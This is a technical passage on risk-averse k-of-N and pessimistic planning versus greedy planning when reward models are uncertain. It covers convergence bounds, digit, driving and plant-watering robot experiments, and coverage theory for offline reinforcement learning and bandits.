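Chen and Bowling proved that their method works for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The driving simulation has no last step, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended the result to continuing tasks with a discount factor γ below 1. They multiply returns by 1 − γ, which puts them on the same scale as rewards. Let U be the largest possible size of a reward, |A| the number of actions and T the number of rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the best of the T policies falls short of the highest possible k-of-N value by at most

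ε = 2U√|A| / ((1 − γ)√T) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p) / T)

A policy picked at random from the T rounds falls short by at most ε/q, with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term comes from regret matching, which keeps the total regret of every action in every state below 2U√(|A|T). Sham Kakade showed earlier that the difference between two policies' returns is an average of these state-by-state regrets, divided by 1 − γ. Keeping regret low in each state separately therefore keeps it low for the whole policy. The second term accounts for random variation in the models drawn each round.

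The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly where its actions lead and is uncertain only about rewards. The agent must also store a separate set of action probabilities for every state, so the number of states must be finite and fairly small. It must compute each policy's return exactly, since an error could make it keep the wrong k models.

Uncertainty about where actions lead makes a cautious policy harder to compute because the agent's history becomes informative. A skid, for example, is evidence that the road is slippery, so a car's best next action depends on its past as well as its present state. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent never observes them while acting, its history contains no information about them, and the present state is enough. Chen and Bowling's simplified model of diabetes treatment has nine states, three actions and three steps. A policy for it needs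 27 decision points if only the rewards are uncertain, and 6,813 if the transitions are uncertain too.

The guarantee is also weak at practical numbers of rounds. In the first digit task, with 11 actions, rewards from 0 to 1, 100 rounds and p = 0.05, ε is about 1.6, which is more than the whole range of rewards. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds. In the driving task, with γ = 0.99, reducing ε to a tenth of U would take about 21 million rounds.

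Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that the policies' returns levelled off quickly and varied little between runs, so the bound is probably very pessimistic. They use the policy from the last of 100 rounds, whereas the theorem covers the best policy or one picked at random, so the evidence that 100 rounds are enough is experimental.

### Subtracting an uncertainty penalty

The main alternative lowers each reward estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, and then plans greedily on the result:

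r̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) − βσ(s, a)

Here μ is the mean of the ensemble's predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The predictions for route A have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 7.9, while the predictions for route B agree. The robot takes route B if β is above about 0.13.

For a single decision, this penalised score can give the same answer as CVaR. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, CVaR at 20% is the mean minus 1.4 standard deviations, and at 5% it is the mean minus about 2.06. The two rules can disagree when the predictions are skewed, because the standard deviation counts unusually high predictions as well as unusually low ones. Suppose the five models predict 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20 for route A. With β at 1, the penalised score is 8 − 6.7 = 1.3, so the robot takes route B, although A is better under every model and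 any k-of-N rule would choose it.

The penalty can also overstate the uncertainty about a sequence of actions. Suppose a route crosses a black floor and then a white one. The rewards for the two crossings are 5 and −5 under one model and −5 and 5 under another, so the route's total is 0 under both, ignoring discounting. Penalizing each crossing separately with β = 1 would still subtract about 14 in total. The k-of-N method adds up each model's rewards over the whole policy before comparing models, so these differences cancel.

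In exchange for these weaknesses, the penalty is much easier to compute.

| | k-of-N | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed about rewards | Many complete reward functions | A mean and a standard deviation for each estimate |
| Planning | Repeated evaluation and adjustment of a policy | One run of an ordinary planner |
| Settings to choose | k and N | β |

The penalty method also works without a model of where actions lead, because an agent can train on the lowered rewards by trial and error.

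*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a version that measures disagreement between networks that predict returns rather than single rewards, and also accounts for disagreement among human annotators. The paper assumes that the error in the reward is at most some function of the measured uncertainty. This is a strong assumption in novel situations, where networks can agree on a wrong value.

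Even if the networks disagree, the penalty is useful only if σ is roughly the right size. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses this for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of responses. The standard way of fitting a reward model to these comparisons gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty. It also gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes the model's confidence less reliable. The paper recommends training on the stated confidence instead, with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

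### Choosing k and N

The ratio k/N roughly sets the fraction of the belief the agent plans for, and a larger N makes the cut-off sharper. Chen and Bowling compared 1-of-5 with 10-of-50 on the diabetes task and got noticeably different policies. The 10-of-50 policy gave up more return under favourable models to gain a little under the worst 20%.

With k fixed at 1, increasing N makes the agent more cautious. If models that predict some danger make up 10% of the belief, ten draws include at least one such model 65% of the time, and twenty draws do 88% of the time. But with k at 1, a single badly trained network can determine the outcome of a round. A larger k reduces this risk.

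Mohammedalamen and colleagues mostly use 1-of-20 for the strongest caution, 1-of-10 for moderate caution and 5-of-10 for slight caution. They leave the choice to the practitioner, since some applications need more caution than others. The practitioner can't use data to compare the settings, because the agent has no rewards from novel situations.

The designer must also decide which situations to rank the models on. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried ranking them by a policy's average reward over a set of novel images, and ranking them separately for each image. A model that predicts low rewards for one shoe may predict high rewards for another, so the models with the worst averages may not be the worst for any particular shoe. Ranking separately uses the worst models for each image, which makes the policy more cautious for the same k and N.

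### Cost and cheaper measures of uncertainty

Every round uses N networks that earlier rounds have not used, so 100 rounds with N = 20 need 2,000 networks. Mohammedalamen and colleagues spent about 50 GPU hours training them for each digit experiment, or 90 seconds per network. For the driving simulation, training took about 833 hours on an ordinary processor, while 100 rounds of policy improvement took roughly three minutes. Once the networks are trained, trying another k takes very little computation.

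Policy evaluation becomes the bottleneck in larger environments. Mohammedalamen and colleagues evaluated each policy separately under each of the N models. They suggest computing once how often the policy visits each state and using those counts to calculate its return under every model.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling needed a different approach because a version of their plant-watering world has more than 10²¹ states. They average the k lowest of N predicted rewards, repeat this for 50 rounds, and train a neural network to plan with the average across rounds. Training the 500 reward models took 83.3 GPU hours, and the 50 rounds took less than 15 seconds. The convergence theorem does not cover this variant, because it ranks individual predictions instead of whole policies. It works more like the penalty method, since it produces one lowered reward function and plans greedily on it.

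Training thousands of networks is impractical when each one is a large language model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, trained on different random resamples of the data. An ensemble this small can easily miss an unlikely danger.

Other methods share most of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes an ensemble of small networks, called heads, that all take input from one pretrained language model. To keep the heads different, training penalizes each one for moving away from its random starting parameters. The zero-point problem also affects heads fitted to comparisons, and *RewardUQ* warns that constant differences between them can inflate the standard deviation.

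*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points to a method that needs only one network. The method keeps everything before the final layer fixed and computes a normal distribution over that layer's weights. It then gets a mean reward and a variance from a single pass through the network and a further calculation, in which the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features. A designer could also draw final-layer weights from this distribution and use each draw as a reward function for k-of-N, instead of training 2,000 networks. However, these reward functions would all share the same features, so they could all score a cactus as if it were a plant.

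## What greedy and cautious agents did in experiments

Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared k-of-N planning with greedy planning using pictures of digits and a small driving simulation. Mohammedalamen and Bowling made the same comparison using their plant-watering robot.

### Clothing and letters in place of digits

In the first digit task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on 60,000 handwritten digits. The reward was 1 for a correct label and 0.25 for asking for help. They then showed the agents 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 handwritten letters.

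The greedy baseline asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. A greedy agent asks only if all ten of its predictions for the digit labels are below 0.25, so one high prediction is enough to stop it from asking. For example, if each prediction independently had a one in three chance of exceeding 0.25, all ten would be below 0.25 only 1.7% of the time.

The table shows how often the greedy baseline and the most cautious policy asked for help. The greedy figures are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

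| Policy | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one network | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, planning for all images together | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, planning for each image separately | 89% | 68% |

The two cautious rows use the same networks and the same k and N. They differ only in whether the agent ranks the reward models by their average over all the images or separately for each image.

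A small example shows why this matters. Suppose there are two shoes and two networks. The first network predicts a reward of 0.9 for calling the first shoe a 7 and 0 for calling the second shoe a 7, and the second network predicts the reverse. Both networks predict an average reward of 0.45 for calling both shoes a 7, which is more than the 0.25 for asking for help. But if the agent plans for the first shoe alone, the worst-case reward for calling it a 7 is 0, so the agent asks for help. Over thousands of images, high and low predictions cancel in the same way, and even the worst networks predict a tolerable average reward.

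It makes sense to plan for decisions together if the agent will make thousands of small ones and only the total matters, and separately if a single decision could do serious harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that this version exaggerates the impact of robustness, so the 89% should not be presented alone as the experiment's result.

Both versions also plan after the new images arrive, because the agent runs its 100 rounds of policy improvement on those images. It needs the whole set in advance to plan for them together, or a new run for each image to plan for them separately.

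Averaging accounts for some of the extra requests for help. The 10-of-10 agent has no aversion to risk, but when the agents planned for all the letters together, it asked for help on about 3% of them, compared with about 1% for the greedy baseline. The 1-of-20 agent asked on 6%, twice the rate of 10-of-10.

The cautious policy asked for help least often on letters that look like digits. When it planned separately, it labelled the letter O as 0 almost every time, which the experiment's rules treat as neither right nor wrong. It labelled S as 5 and I as 1 about 80% of the time, and L as 1 and Z as 2 about 70% of the time. It asked for help about 90% of the time on E, F and R.

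### The price on familiar digits

Caution could also make an agent ask for help with digits it can name. When 1-of-20 planned for all the familiar test digits together, it named 99.35% correctly, almost the same as 10-of-10. When it planned for each digit separately, it named 96.87% correctly and asked for help on 2.83%. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report in their main text that their two most cautious policies asked for help on less than 2% of the digits. The appendix tables support this for 1-of-10, which asked on 1.72%, but not for 1-of-20.

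The researchers also varied the reward for help. The table shows the results on familiar digits for agents that planned separately. The share of wrong labels is calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward for help | Policy | Correct | Asked for help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10-of-10 | 99.39% | 0.00% | 0.61% |
| 0.1 | 1-of-20 | 98.83% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
| 0.25 | 10-of-10 | 99.39% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
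| 0.25 | 1-of-20 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 10-of-10 | 99.10% | 0.52% | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 1-of-20 | 92.37% | 7.63% | 0.00% |

With help worth 0.25, the change from 10-of-10 to 1-of-20 avoided 29 mistakes per 10,000 digits but gave up 252 correct answers. Each mistake avoided gained 0.25 and each correct answer given up lost 0.75, so the average reward fell slightly, by about 0.018 per digit. With the same set of answers, caution would have raised the average reward only if the task, which has no penalty for a wrong label, had imposed one of more than about 6.3.

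When help was worth only 0.1, the cautious policy almost never asked for it on familiar digits and made almost twice as many mistakes, probably because it acts on the worst networks and so loses much of the accuracy of averaging. On novel images, cautious agents also asked less often when help was worth 0.1, but they asked almost every time when it was worth 0.5. How cautious an agent looks in this task therefore depends heavily on the value the designer assigned to help.

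### Acting cautiously without a fixed safe action

The second task has no help action, and low numbers are the cautious choice because mistakes with them carry smaller penalties. On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower numbers on average than either the greedy baseline or the 10-of-10 agent, with both ways of planning. The preference for low numbers became stronger as k/N fell. On letters, the order of the policies was the same, but the differences were smaller when the agents planned for all the images together.

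This is the clearest evidence in the digit experiments that risk aversion changes what an agent does, beyond the effect of averaging. The agent had to learn from the rewards for digits that low numbers were safer.

The greedy networks labeled the letter E an 8 about 40% of the time and a 0 about 10% of the time. The 1-of-20 policy, planning separately, reversed these proportions. On F and G, it spread its answers fairly evenly over most of the digits. Mixing answers can also be a form of caution, because the agent then doesn't depend on any one network's guess, much like the robot that tossed a coin to choose between two floors.

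The third task keeps these rewards and adds a help action, worth 1/20 when a signal shows that help is available and −11/9 when it is not. On both clothing and letters, the risk-averse policies asked for help much more often than the others when help was available. When help was unavailable, the risk-averse policies never asked for it and chose low numbers instead.

So the agents did not simply learn that one action is always safe. The picture was new, but the signal was familiar, because the training data contained digits both with and without help available. The task does not test what an agent would do if the signal were also unfamiliar, or if it were wrong.

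The price on familiar digits was much higher in this task. The table again gives results for agents that planned separately.

| Help | Policy | Correct | Asked for help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 10-of-10 | 99.28% | 0.07% | 0.65% |
| Available | 1-of-20 | 84.13% | 10.42% | 5.45% |
| Unavailable | 10-of-10 | 99.31% | 0.00% | 0.69% |
| Unavailable | 1-of-20 | 88.54% | 0.00% | 11.46% |

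These requests for help give up a lot of expected reward. A correctly named 9 earns 10, so an agent that maximises expected reward should name a 9 if it is more than about 11% sure, and a 0 if it is more than about 22% sure. The networks together could identify more than 99% of the digits, yet the cautious policy asked for help with one in ten. Without help, it was wrong more than 16 times as often as 10-of-10. For the second task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues report only that all the policies labelled nearly all familiar digits correctly. The third task without help has the same ten rewards, so given its results, exact figures would be useful for the second task too.

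### How much data caution needs

Risk aversion had no effect on novel images when the researchers trained the networks on 600 digits, and the largest effect with 6,000. In this version of the first task, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards. A network could have learned the reward for help from a single example without the noise, but now needed many to learn that it averages 0.25 for every picture.

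The table shows the results for agents that planned separately. The rates for letters are averages of the researchers' rounded figures for each letter. The same calculation gives about 67% for the original task, close to the reported 68%.

| Training images | Letters: 1-of-20 asked | Digits: 1-of-20 asked | Digits: 1-of-20 wrong | Digits: 10-of-10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | about 25% | 5.80% | 7.24% | 3.60% |
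| 6,000 | about 72% | 9.08% | 2.14% | 1.21% |
| 60,000 | about 67% | 2.47% | 0.92% | 0.61% |

Even with 600 images, 1-of-20 asked for help on about a quarter of the letters, compared with about a tenth for single greedy networks. Since a lower k made no difference, the increase probably came from averaging. But a lower k did matter on familiar digits, where 1-of-20 asked for help on 5.80% of the images and 10-of-10 on only 0.29%. With too little data, risk aversion therefore made the agent ask for more help with digits but no more with shoes, the opposite of what a designer would want.

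The effect may have peaked at 6,000 images because more data can both enable caution and reduce it. With more data, the networks learn that help has a steady reward, which makes caution possible. But they also agree more often about digits, and perhaps about letters that resemble digits, so the agent has less disagreement to be cautious about.

The length of training also varied with the amount of data, from about 100,000 parameter updates per network with 600 images to 47,000 with 6,000 images and 12,000 with 60,000 images. Undertraining therefore can't explain the result for 600 images, but long training may explain part of it, because so many updates on so few examples could have led the networks to memorise the noise.

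### Driving past obstacles

A digit task involves a single decision, so the driving simulation tests whether caution also works when one action affects what the agent can do later. The world is a grid with two lanes of road and a ditch on either side. The car can accelerate, brake, keep going or change lanes, at speeds from 0 to 3. It sees two rows ahead, so at full speed it can reach a space it has not seen.

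The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each space of ditch it drives over, and twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear on the road only in the test.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran each of their six policies five times. The more risk-averse policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. The policies with little or no risk aversion drove at full speed almost all the time.

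The cautious policies' choice makes sense if a network extends the penalty for obstacles from the ditch to the road. At speed 3, the car gains 3 per step and would lose 6 in a collision. At speed 2, it gains 2 per step and can see every space it is about to reach. If it avoids every collision at speed 2, slowing down gives a higher total reward when the car would otherwise hit something more than once every six steps on average. If the network predicts a heavier penalty, slowing down is the better choice even when collisions are rarer.

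This comparison is more informative than the one on clothing, because the researchers could count collisions, and few people would dispute that a car should avoid them. But the researchers still don't define a reward for the test world. If the new obstacles were plastic bags, the car would make less progress by slowing down and gain nothing, yet it would look just as cautious in the results.

The design also helped the car considerably. The training data included every possible transition in the familiar world, so the networks had complete information about familiar driving. Each network also received a separate input channel that marked obstacles, whether they lay in a ditch or on the road, so it could carry the penalty over by relying on that channel. A car with only a camera would first have to recognise that a new object was an obstacle.

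The planner also knew the transition probabilities of the test world, including how often obstacles would appear on the road. The car was uncertain about how bad a collision would be, but not about how likely one was. A car that meets its first obstacle would not normally know these probabilities, and in practice it may need them just as much as the reward.

### The botanical garden

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested caution in a larger version of their plant-watering world. The monitored half of the room contained four ordinary plants and four cacti, so this time the robot could observe the penalty for watering a cactus. The other half contained the same mix plus four novel plants. The robot's three on-off channels again showed ordinary plants as 1, 1, 0 and cacti as 0, 1, 1. Bare floor was 0, 0, 0, and the novel plants used the five remaining combinations.

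A simple model shows what the data do and do not settle. Suppose the predicted reward for watering a dry object is

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is 1 if the channel is on and 0 if it is off. Watering the floor earns −0.2, so b = −0.2. Watering a dry plant earns 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1.2. Watering a cactus earns −1, so w₂ + w₃ = −0.8. These equations leave w₂ free. The prediction for a plant with the code 1, 0, 0 is 1 − w₂, which can be positive or negative without any error on the observed rewards.

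Training methods often favour small weights, and the smallest weights that fit have w₂ at about 0.13. The table compares the resulting predictions with how many times per episode the robot watered each kind of plant. The robot's networks were not linear, but the simple model predicts which codes the robot would water.

| Plant | Linear prediction | Greedy | 10-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
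| Ordinary, monitored half | 1.00 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.77 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 1 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The greedy robot watered the plant with code 1, 0, 0 more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call it a "super-plant" and suggest that the robot watered it more because its code is the exact inverse of a cactus's. The 1-of-10 policy watered it 0.75 times per episode, about a fifth as often as the greedy policy did.

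The greedy figure, an average over 30 training runs, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02. A few extreme runs could produce an interval this wide. For example, if two robots watered the plant 60 times per episode and the other 28 never did, the average would be 4.0. The reported ratio between the two policies is 0.19, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.20, but this interval can't include the uncertainty in the greedy figure. Dividing the cautious figure of 0.75 by the two ends of the greedy interval gives ratios from 0.09 to 0.93. The data support a reduction, but it could be anywhere from slight to more than tenfold.

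Most of the reduction also came from something other than risk aversion. In the supplementary results, the 10-of-10 policy watered the super-plant 1.23 times per episode, and the drop from 4.01 to 1.23 is about 85% of the full drop to 0.75. The same results confirm that ordinary plants were watered more because of averaging or the change of optimisation method. The 10-of-10 policy watered ordinary plants in the monitored half 1.46 times as often as the greedy policy did, and risk aversion then reduced this to 1.29 times.

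The risk-averse 1-of-10 agent watered novel plants about 0.5 fewer times per episode than the risk-neutral 10-of-10 agent, and ordinary plants about 1.2 fewer times. If watering an ordinary plant gave a reward of 1 and watering a novel plant was harmful, the penalty for each harmful watering would have to be about 2.3 for the two agents to do equally well. The penalty for watering a cactus is only 1. These figures are rough, since the confidence intervals for ordinary plants overlap, but they suggest that most of the benefit in this world was available without risk aversion.

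### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Caution can fail when the networks agree on a wrong answer. The 1-of-20 policy's networks agree that a letter O is a zero, so if labelling letters as digits did harm, the policy would do that harm on almost every O. Drawing more networks would not help if they all made the same mistake.

The same could happen with the super-plant. In the linear model, the data allow any value of w₂, and watering the plant is harmful if w₂ is above 1. But if all the members of an ensemble learned weights close to the smallest ones that fit, they would predict a reward near 0.87, and even 1-of-10 would water the plant. The robot's real networks disagreed enough to reduce the watering but not to stop it.

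Repeating an experiment with the same networks does not reveal errors of this kind. Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran the k-of-N method ten times on each digit task, each time using the same 2,000 networks in a different order. The results varied little between runs, which shows that the order made little difference, but a new ensemble or one with a different design might behave differently. All 2,000 networks had the same architecture, which the researchers chose because it outperformed two others.

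To find errors that reward models share, an experimenter needs novel situations with true rewards that are hidden from the agent and used only to score it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling had built such a world for their earlier experiment with unfamiliar cacti, but they did not report any cautious policies there. On average over ten training runs, the greedy robots tended to water the cacti as if they were plants. This suggests that many separately trained reward models made the same mistake. If so, a cautious robot with an ensemble of those models might have watered the cacti too.

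## When greedy planning performs well

The greedy robots watered cacti because they had never seen the penalty for doing so. When the unmonitored half of the room held only ordinary plants, robots of the same design did almost as well as possible.

### Where extrapolation was sound

In this half-room task, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot observe rewards only on the left. The task is formally unsolvable, because the robot's data are consistent with its owners wanting the plants on the right to stay dry. Over ten training runs, the robot nevertheless earned about as much reward on the right as on the left, and its reward model was almost equally accurate on both sides.

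Several features of the task made this possible. The true reward for watering a dry plant is the same on both sides. Every kind of object on the right, at every level of dryness, also occurs on the left, and plants start each episode in new random positions, so the data contain many layouts. The reward model has no input that shows whether monitoring is on, so it can't learn that watering is good only under observation. Its input does include the walls, which make some views on the left look different from those on the right. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute a negligible remaining difference in reward to the walls.

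They also tried two ways of handling missing rewards without a reward model, and both did worse. A robot that counted every missing reward as zero watered only the plants on the left and often spilled water on the floor. Zero is too low for watering a dry plant and too high for a spill, so this robot had no reason to avoid spills on the right. A robot that discarded every step without a reward watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

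Caution would probably have changed little, since separately trained networks make similar predictions about ordinary plants. For the same reason, caution would not have helped if the plants on the right had been realistic plastic ones. The greedy robot succeeded because its assumption about the right half was true, though it could not have verified that assumption from its data.

In another task, the robot chooses at every step whether to ask for monitoring. Asking subtracts 0.2 from the robot's return and reveals the reward for that step. If the robot doesn't ask, it still earns the reward but doesn't see it. Watering a dry plant is worth 0.8 with monitoring and 1 without. The robot has to ask at first to learn about rewards, but should stop once it can predict them. The greedy robot soon stopped asking, and its return came close to the best possible.

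The robot that counted missing rewards as zero never stopped asking for monitoring. It valued watering at 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without, which explains why it asked while watering but not why it also asked while moving around. Asking at all 100 steps of an episode subtracts 20 from the robot's reward, as much as it earns from 20 successful waterings.

Paid monitoring requires less extrapolation than the half-room task because the robot can pay to observe the reward for any action. Early in training, it explored randomly and collected monitored examples of watering plants and spilling water. By the time it stopped asking for monitoring, almost everything it encountered was familiar.

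### What each kind of planning has to get right

A short derivation shows which errors matter to each kind of planner. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among several options. Let R(a) be the true reward for option a, R̂(a) the estimate, and b(a) a bound on the error, so that R̂(a) is within b(a) of R(a). Write a* for the best option and g for the greedy choice. As with whole policies, the greedy agent's regret is at most the amount by which it underrates a* plus the amount by which it overrates g, and so at most b(a*) + b(g). Nobody knows in advance which option will have the highest estimate, so a guarantee has to allow for the largest error bound of all:

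greedy regret ≤ b(a*) + maxₐ b(a)

A pessimistic agent instead picks the option p with the highest value of R̂(a) − b(a), the lowest reward that the error bound allows. Therefore

R(p) ≥ R̂(p) − b(p) ≥ R̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ R(a*) − 2b(a*)

and its regret is at most 2b(a*). Only the uncertainty about the best option remains.

Suppose a robot can choose among twenty routes and knows the reward for the best one to within 0.2. If its estimates for some other routes could be off by as much as 6, greedy planning guarantees a reward within 6.2 of the best, while pessimistic planning guarantees one within 0.4. If the robot knows the reward for every route to within 0.2, both guarantees are 0.4. Pessimism therefore improves the guarantee only when the agent knows some rewards less precisely than the best option's.

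*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses this argument to introduce pessimism for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a more general version, in which the agent can be compared with any option. A pessimist does nearly as well as any good option that it knows well, even if it is very uncertain about the best one. The paper also points out that one large overestimate can mislead a greedy agent, while underestimates do serious harm only if they affect every good option.

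These are upper limits on regret, and a greedy agent may do much better than its limit. Buckman and colleagues argue that it usually won't in realistic problems, because there are far more bad policies than good ones and the data provide little information about most of them. The agent will probably overestimate some bad policies and choose one.

The experiments used a small grid world and four simplified Atari games, with datasets that ranged from near-optimal to random play. Agents that took the data at face value did well when the data came from random play and badly when it came from an optimal player. This makes sense because an expert makes few mistakes, so the data contain little information about how bad mistakes are. Agents that copied the recorded behaviour did better as the recorded player improved. The pessimistic agents mostly combined the strengths of both. All of these agents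 had to learn the effects of their actions as well as the rewards, so the results don't isolate errors about rewards.

### Coverage over many steps

For an agent that takes many steps, a guarantee depends on how well the data represent whole policies. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of its time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two:

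C(π) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A policy that spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the data has a ratio of at least 10. If the policy does anything that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite.

A dataset has all-policy coverage if this ratio is modest for every policy the planner could choose. It has single-policy coverage if the ratio is modest for the best policy, or for another good enough policy. Jiang and Xie's guarantee for planning on point estimates requires all-policy coverage, while their guarantee for pessimistic planning requires only single-policy coverage. Both guarantees also assume that the learner's family of functions can represent the values it has to estimate.

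With n examples, both guarantees scale with √(C/n), so the data needed for a given guarantee is proportional to C. If the ratio C is 10 for the best policy and 10,000 for the worst-covered one, greedy planning on point estimates needs a thousand times as much data as cautious planning for the same guarantee.

All-policy coverage is often impossible to achieve. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped task, where every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and the ratio for the worst-covered path is about that large no matter how the designer collects the data.

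Pessimism also has a limit. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if the ratio is infinite for the policy the agent should learn, no method can reliably improve towards that policy without further assumptions.

### Coverage through shared features

One such assumption is that the reward depends on features that familiar and novel situations share. Suppose a delivery robot's reward for crossing a floor is

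r = w₁ × (1 if wet) + w₂ × (1 if sloping)

plus some noise. Half of its data come from wet, level floors and half from dry ramps, and it has never crossed a wet ramp. The coverage ratio for a policy that crosses one is infinite, but the robot can learn w₁ from the wet floors and w₂ from the ramps, and add them.

Jiang and Xie give a measure of coverage for models that are linear in their features. If φ is the list of features and φ̄ is its average under the policy, then

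coverage = φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The measure is small if the data vary in the directions that matter to the policy. In the example, Σ has ½ in both places on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and a single crossing of the wet ramp has φ = (1, 1), so the measure is 2 + 2 = 4. The variance of the robot's prediction is this number times the noise variance, divided by n. With 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the prediction has a standard error of only 0.2.

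This accuracy depends entirely on the two effects being additive. If a wet ramp is much more slippery than one would expect from a wet floor and a dry ramp, the prediction can be wrong by any amount, and the data will contain no sign of the error.

The same reasoning explains why the botanical garden was much harder than the half-room. In the linear model of the garden, the data did not determine one weight, and the predictions for all five novel codes depend on it. The reward from watering any one of these plants would determine the other predictions. In the half-room, every code on the right was already in the data from the left.

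Shared features help greedy planning only if the designer has good reason to believe that the reward depends on them in the same way everywhere. A neural network learns its own features, which makes this harder to judge.

### No rule is best for every dataset

The guarantees above favour pessimism when coverage is uneven, but a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better result on a particular problem. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examine this for bandits, which are problems with a single decision where each option has its own data. The agent has nᵢ noisy observations of option i and picks the option with the highest score:

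score = (average observed reward) + α/√nᵢ

The agent is greedy when α is 0 and optimistic when α is positive. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic by penalising options with few observations. Xiao and colleagues prove that every α within a certain range on either side of zero has the same worst-case guarantee, which is proportional to 1/√(min nᵢ) apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

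This is consistent with the derivation above. The pessimistic guarantee of 2b(a*) is small if the agent knows the best option well, but in the worst case the best option has the fewest observations, and pessimism then offers no advantage.

The rules can still behave very differently on the same problem. Suppose one good option is worth 0.8, nine bad options are worth 0.2 each, and each observation has noise with standard deviation 1. In one case, the agent has observed the good option 10,000 times and each bad option once. In the other, it has observed each bad option 10,000 times and the good option once. The table shows how often each rule picks the good option, with α set to −2, 0 or 2.

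| Rule | Good option well sampled | Bad options well sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 96% | 8% |
| Greedy | 6% | 72% |
| Optimistic | almost never | over 99% |

When a greedy agent knows the good option well, it is very likely to see a lucky result from at least one of the nine bad options and choose that option instead. A pessimistic agent usually stays with a bad option if those are the only ones it knows well, even though the remaining option is better.

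Records of competent people at work tend to resemble the first case. The second case could arise if the data came from untrained operators or from an old system that its designers wanted to replace. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 options. Pessimism did best when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the data contained very few observations of the top options.

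They also prove that no rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which its regret is many times that of another rule with a similar worst-case guarantee, and this factor grows without limit as the amount of data increases. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, so a rule that leans towards one option does very well on one problem and badly on the other. The greedy rule has the smallest possible worst-case regret on this pair.

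The result can matter little in practice because the regrets can be tiny. The two options in the proof are worth 1 and 0, and with 100 observations of each, the greedy rule's regret is less than a trillionth. Another rule's regret may be far smaller, but no designer would notice the difference.

### How often pessimism has the better guarantee

Xiao and colleagues then compare the rules across typical patterns of data. They pick m of k options at random, let the number of observations of those options grow without limit, and keep one observation of each of the others. Pessimism has a lower regret bound than optimism unless the m well-sampled options are exactly the m worst. With ten options, five of them well sampled, pessimism therefore has the better bound in at least 251 of the 252 possible patterns. The same argument applies when pessimism is compared with the greedy rule.

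This is because a pessimistic agent needs plenty of data on only one good option. In this example, at least one of the best three options is well sampled in 92% of the patterns. The greedy rule's bound is small only if the agent has plenty of data on a good option and on every option worse than it. If "good" means one of the best three, that requires data on at least eight options, but the agent has data on only five.

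The figure of 251 in 252 comes from comparing upper bounds, so it doesn't mean that pessimism earns more reward that often. When Xiao and colleagues checked actual performance in simulations with two options, pessimism and optimism were each best on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which pessimism was best quickly approached 100%.

A more serious limit is that real data don't cover options at random. A designer who knows how people collected the data should use that knowledge instead of treating all 252 patterns as equally likely. The theory also assumes at least one observation of every option. An agent has no observations of a novel action, only an extrapolated reward, and a count of observations doesn't measure the error in that reward.

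Xiao and colleagues give another justification for pessimism by comparing an agent's regret with how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. A pessimistic agent's regret shrinks as that estimate improves, but a greedy agent's may not. Suppose one of two options is worth 0.1 more than the other, and a greedy agent has observed the worse option only once. The agent will choose the worse option at least 46% of the time, however much data it has on the better one.

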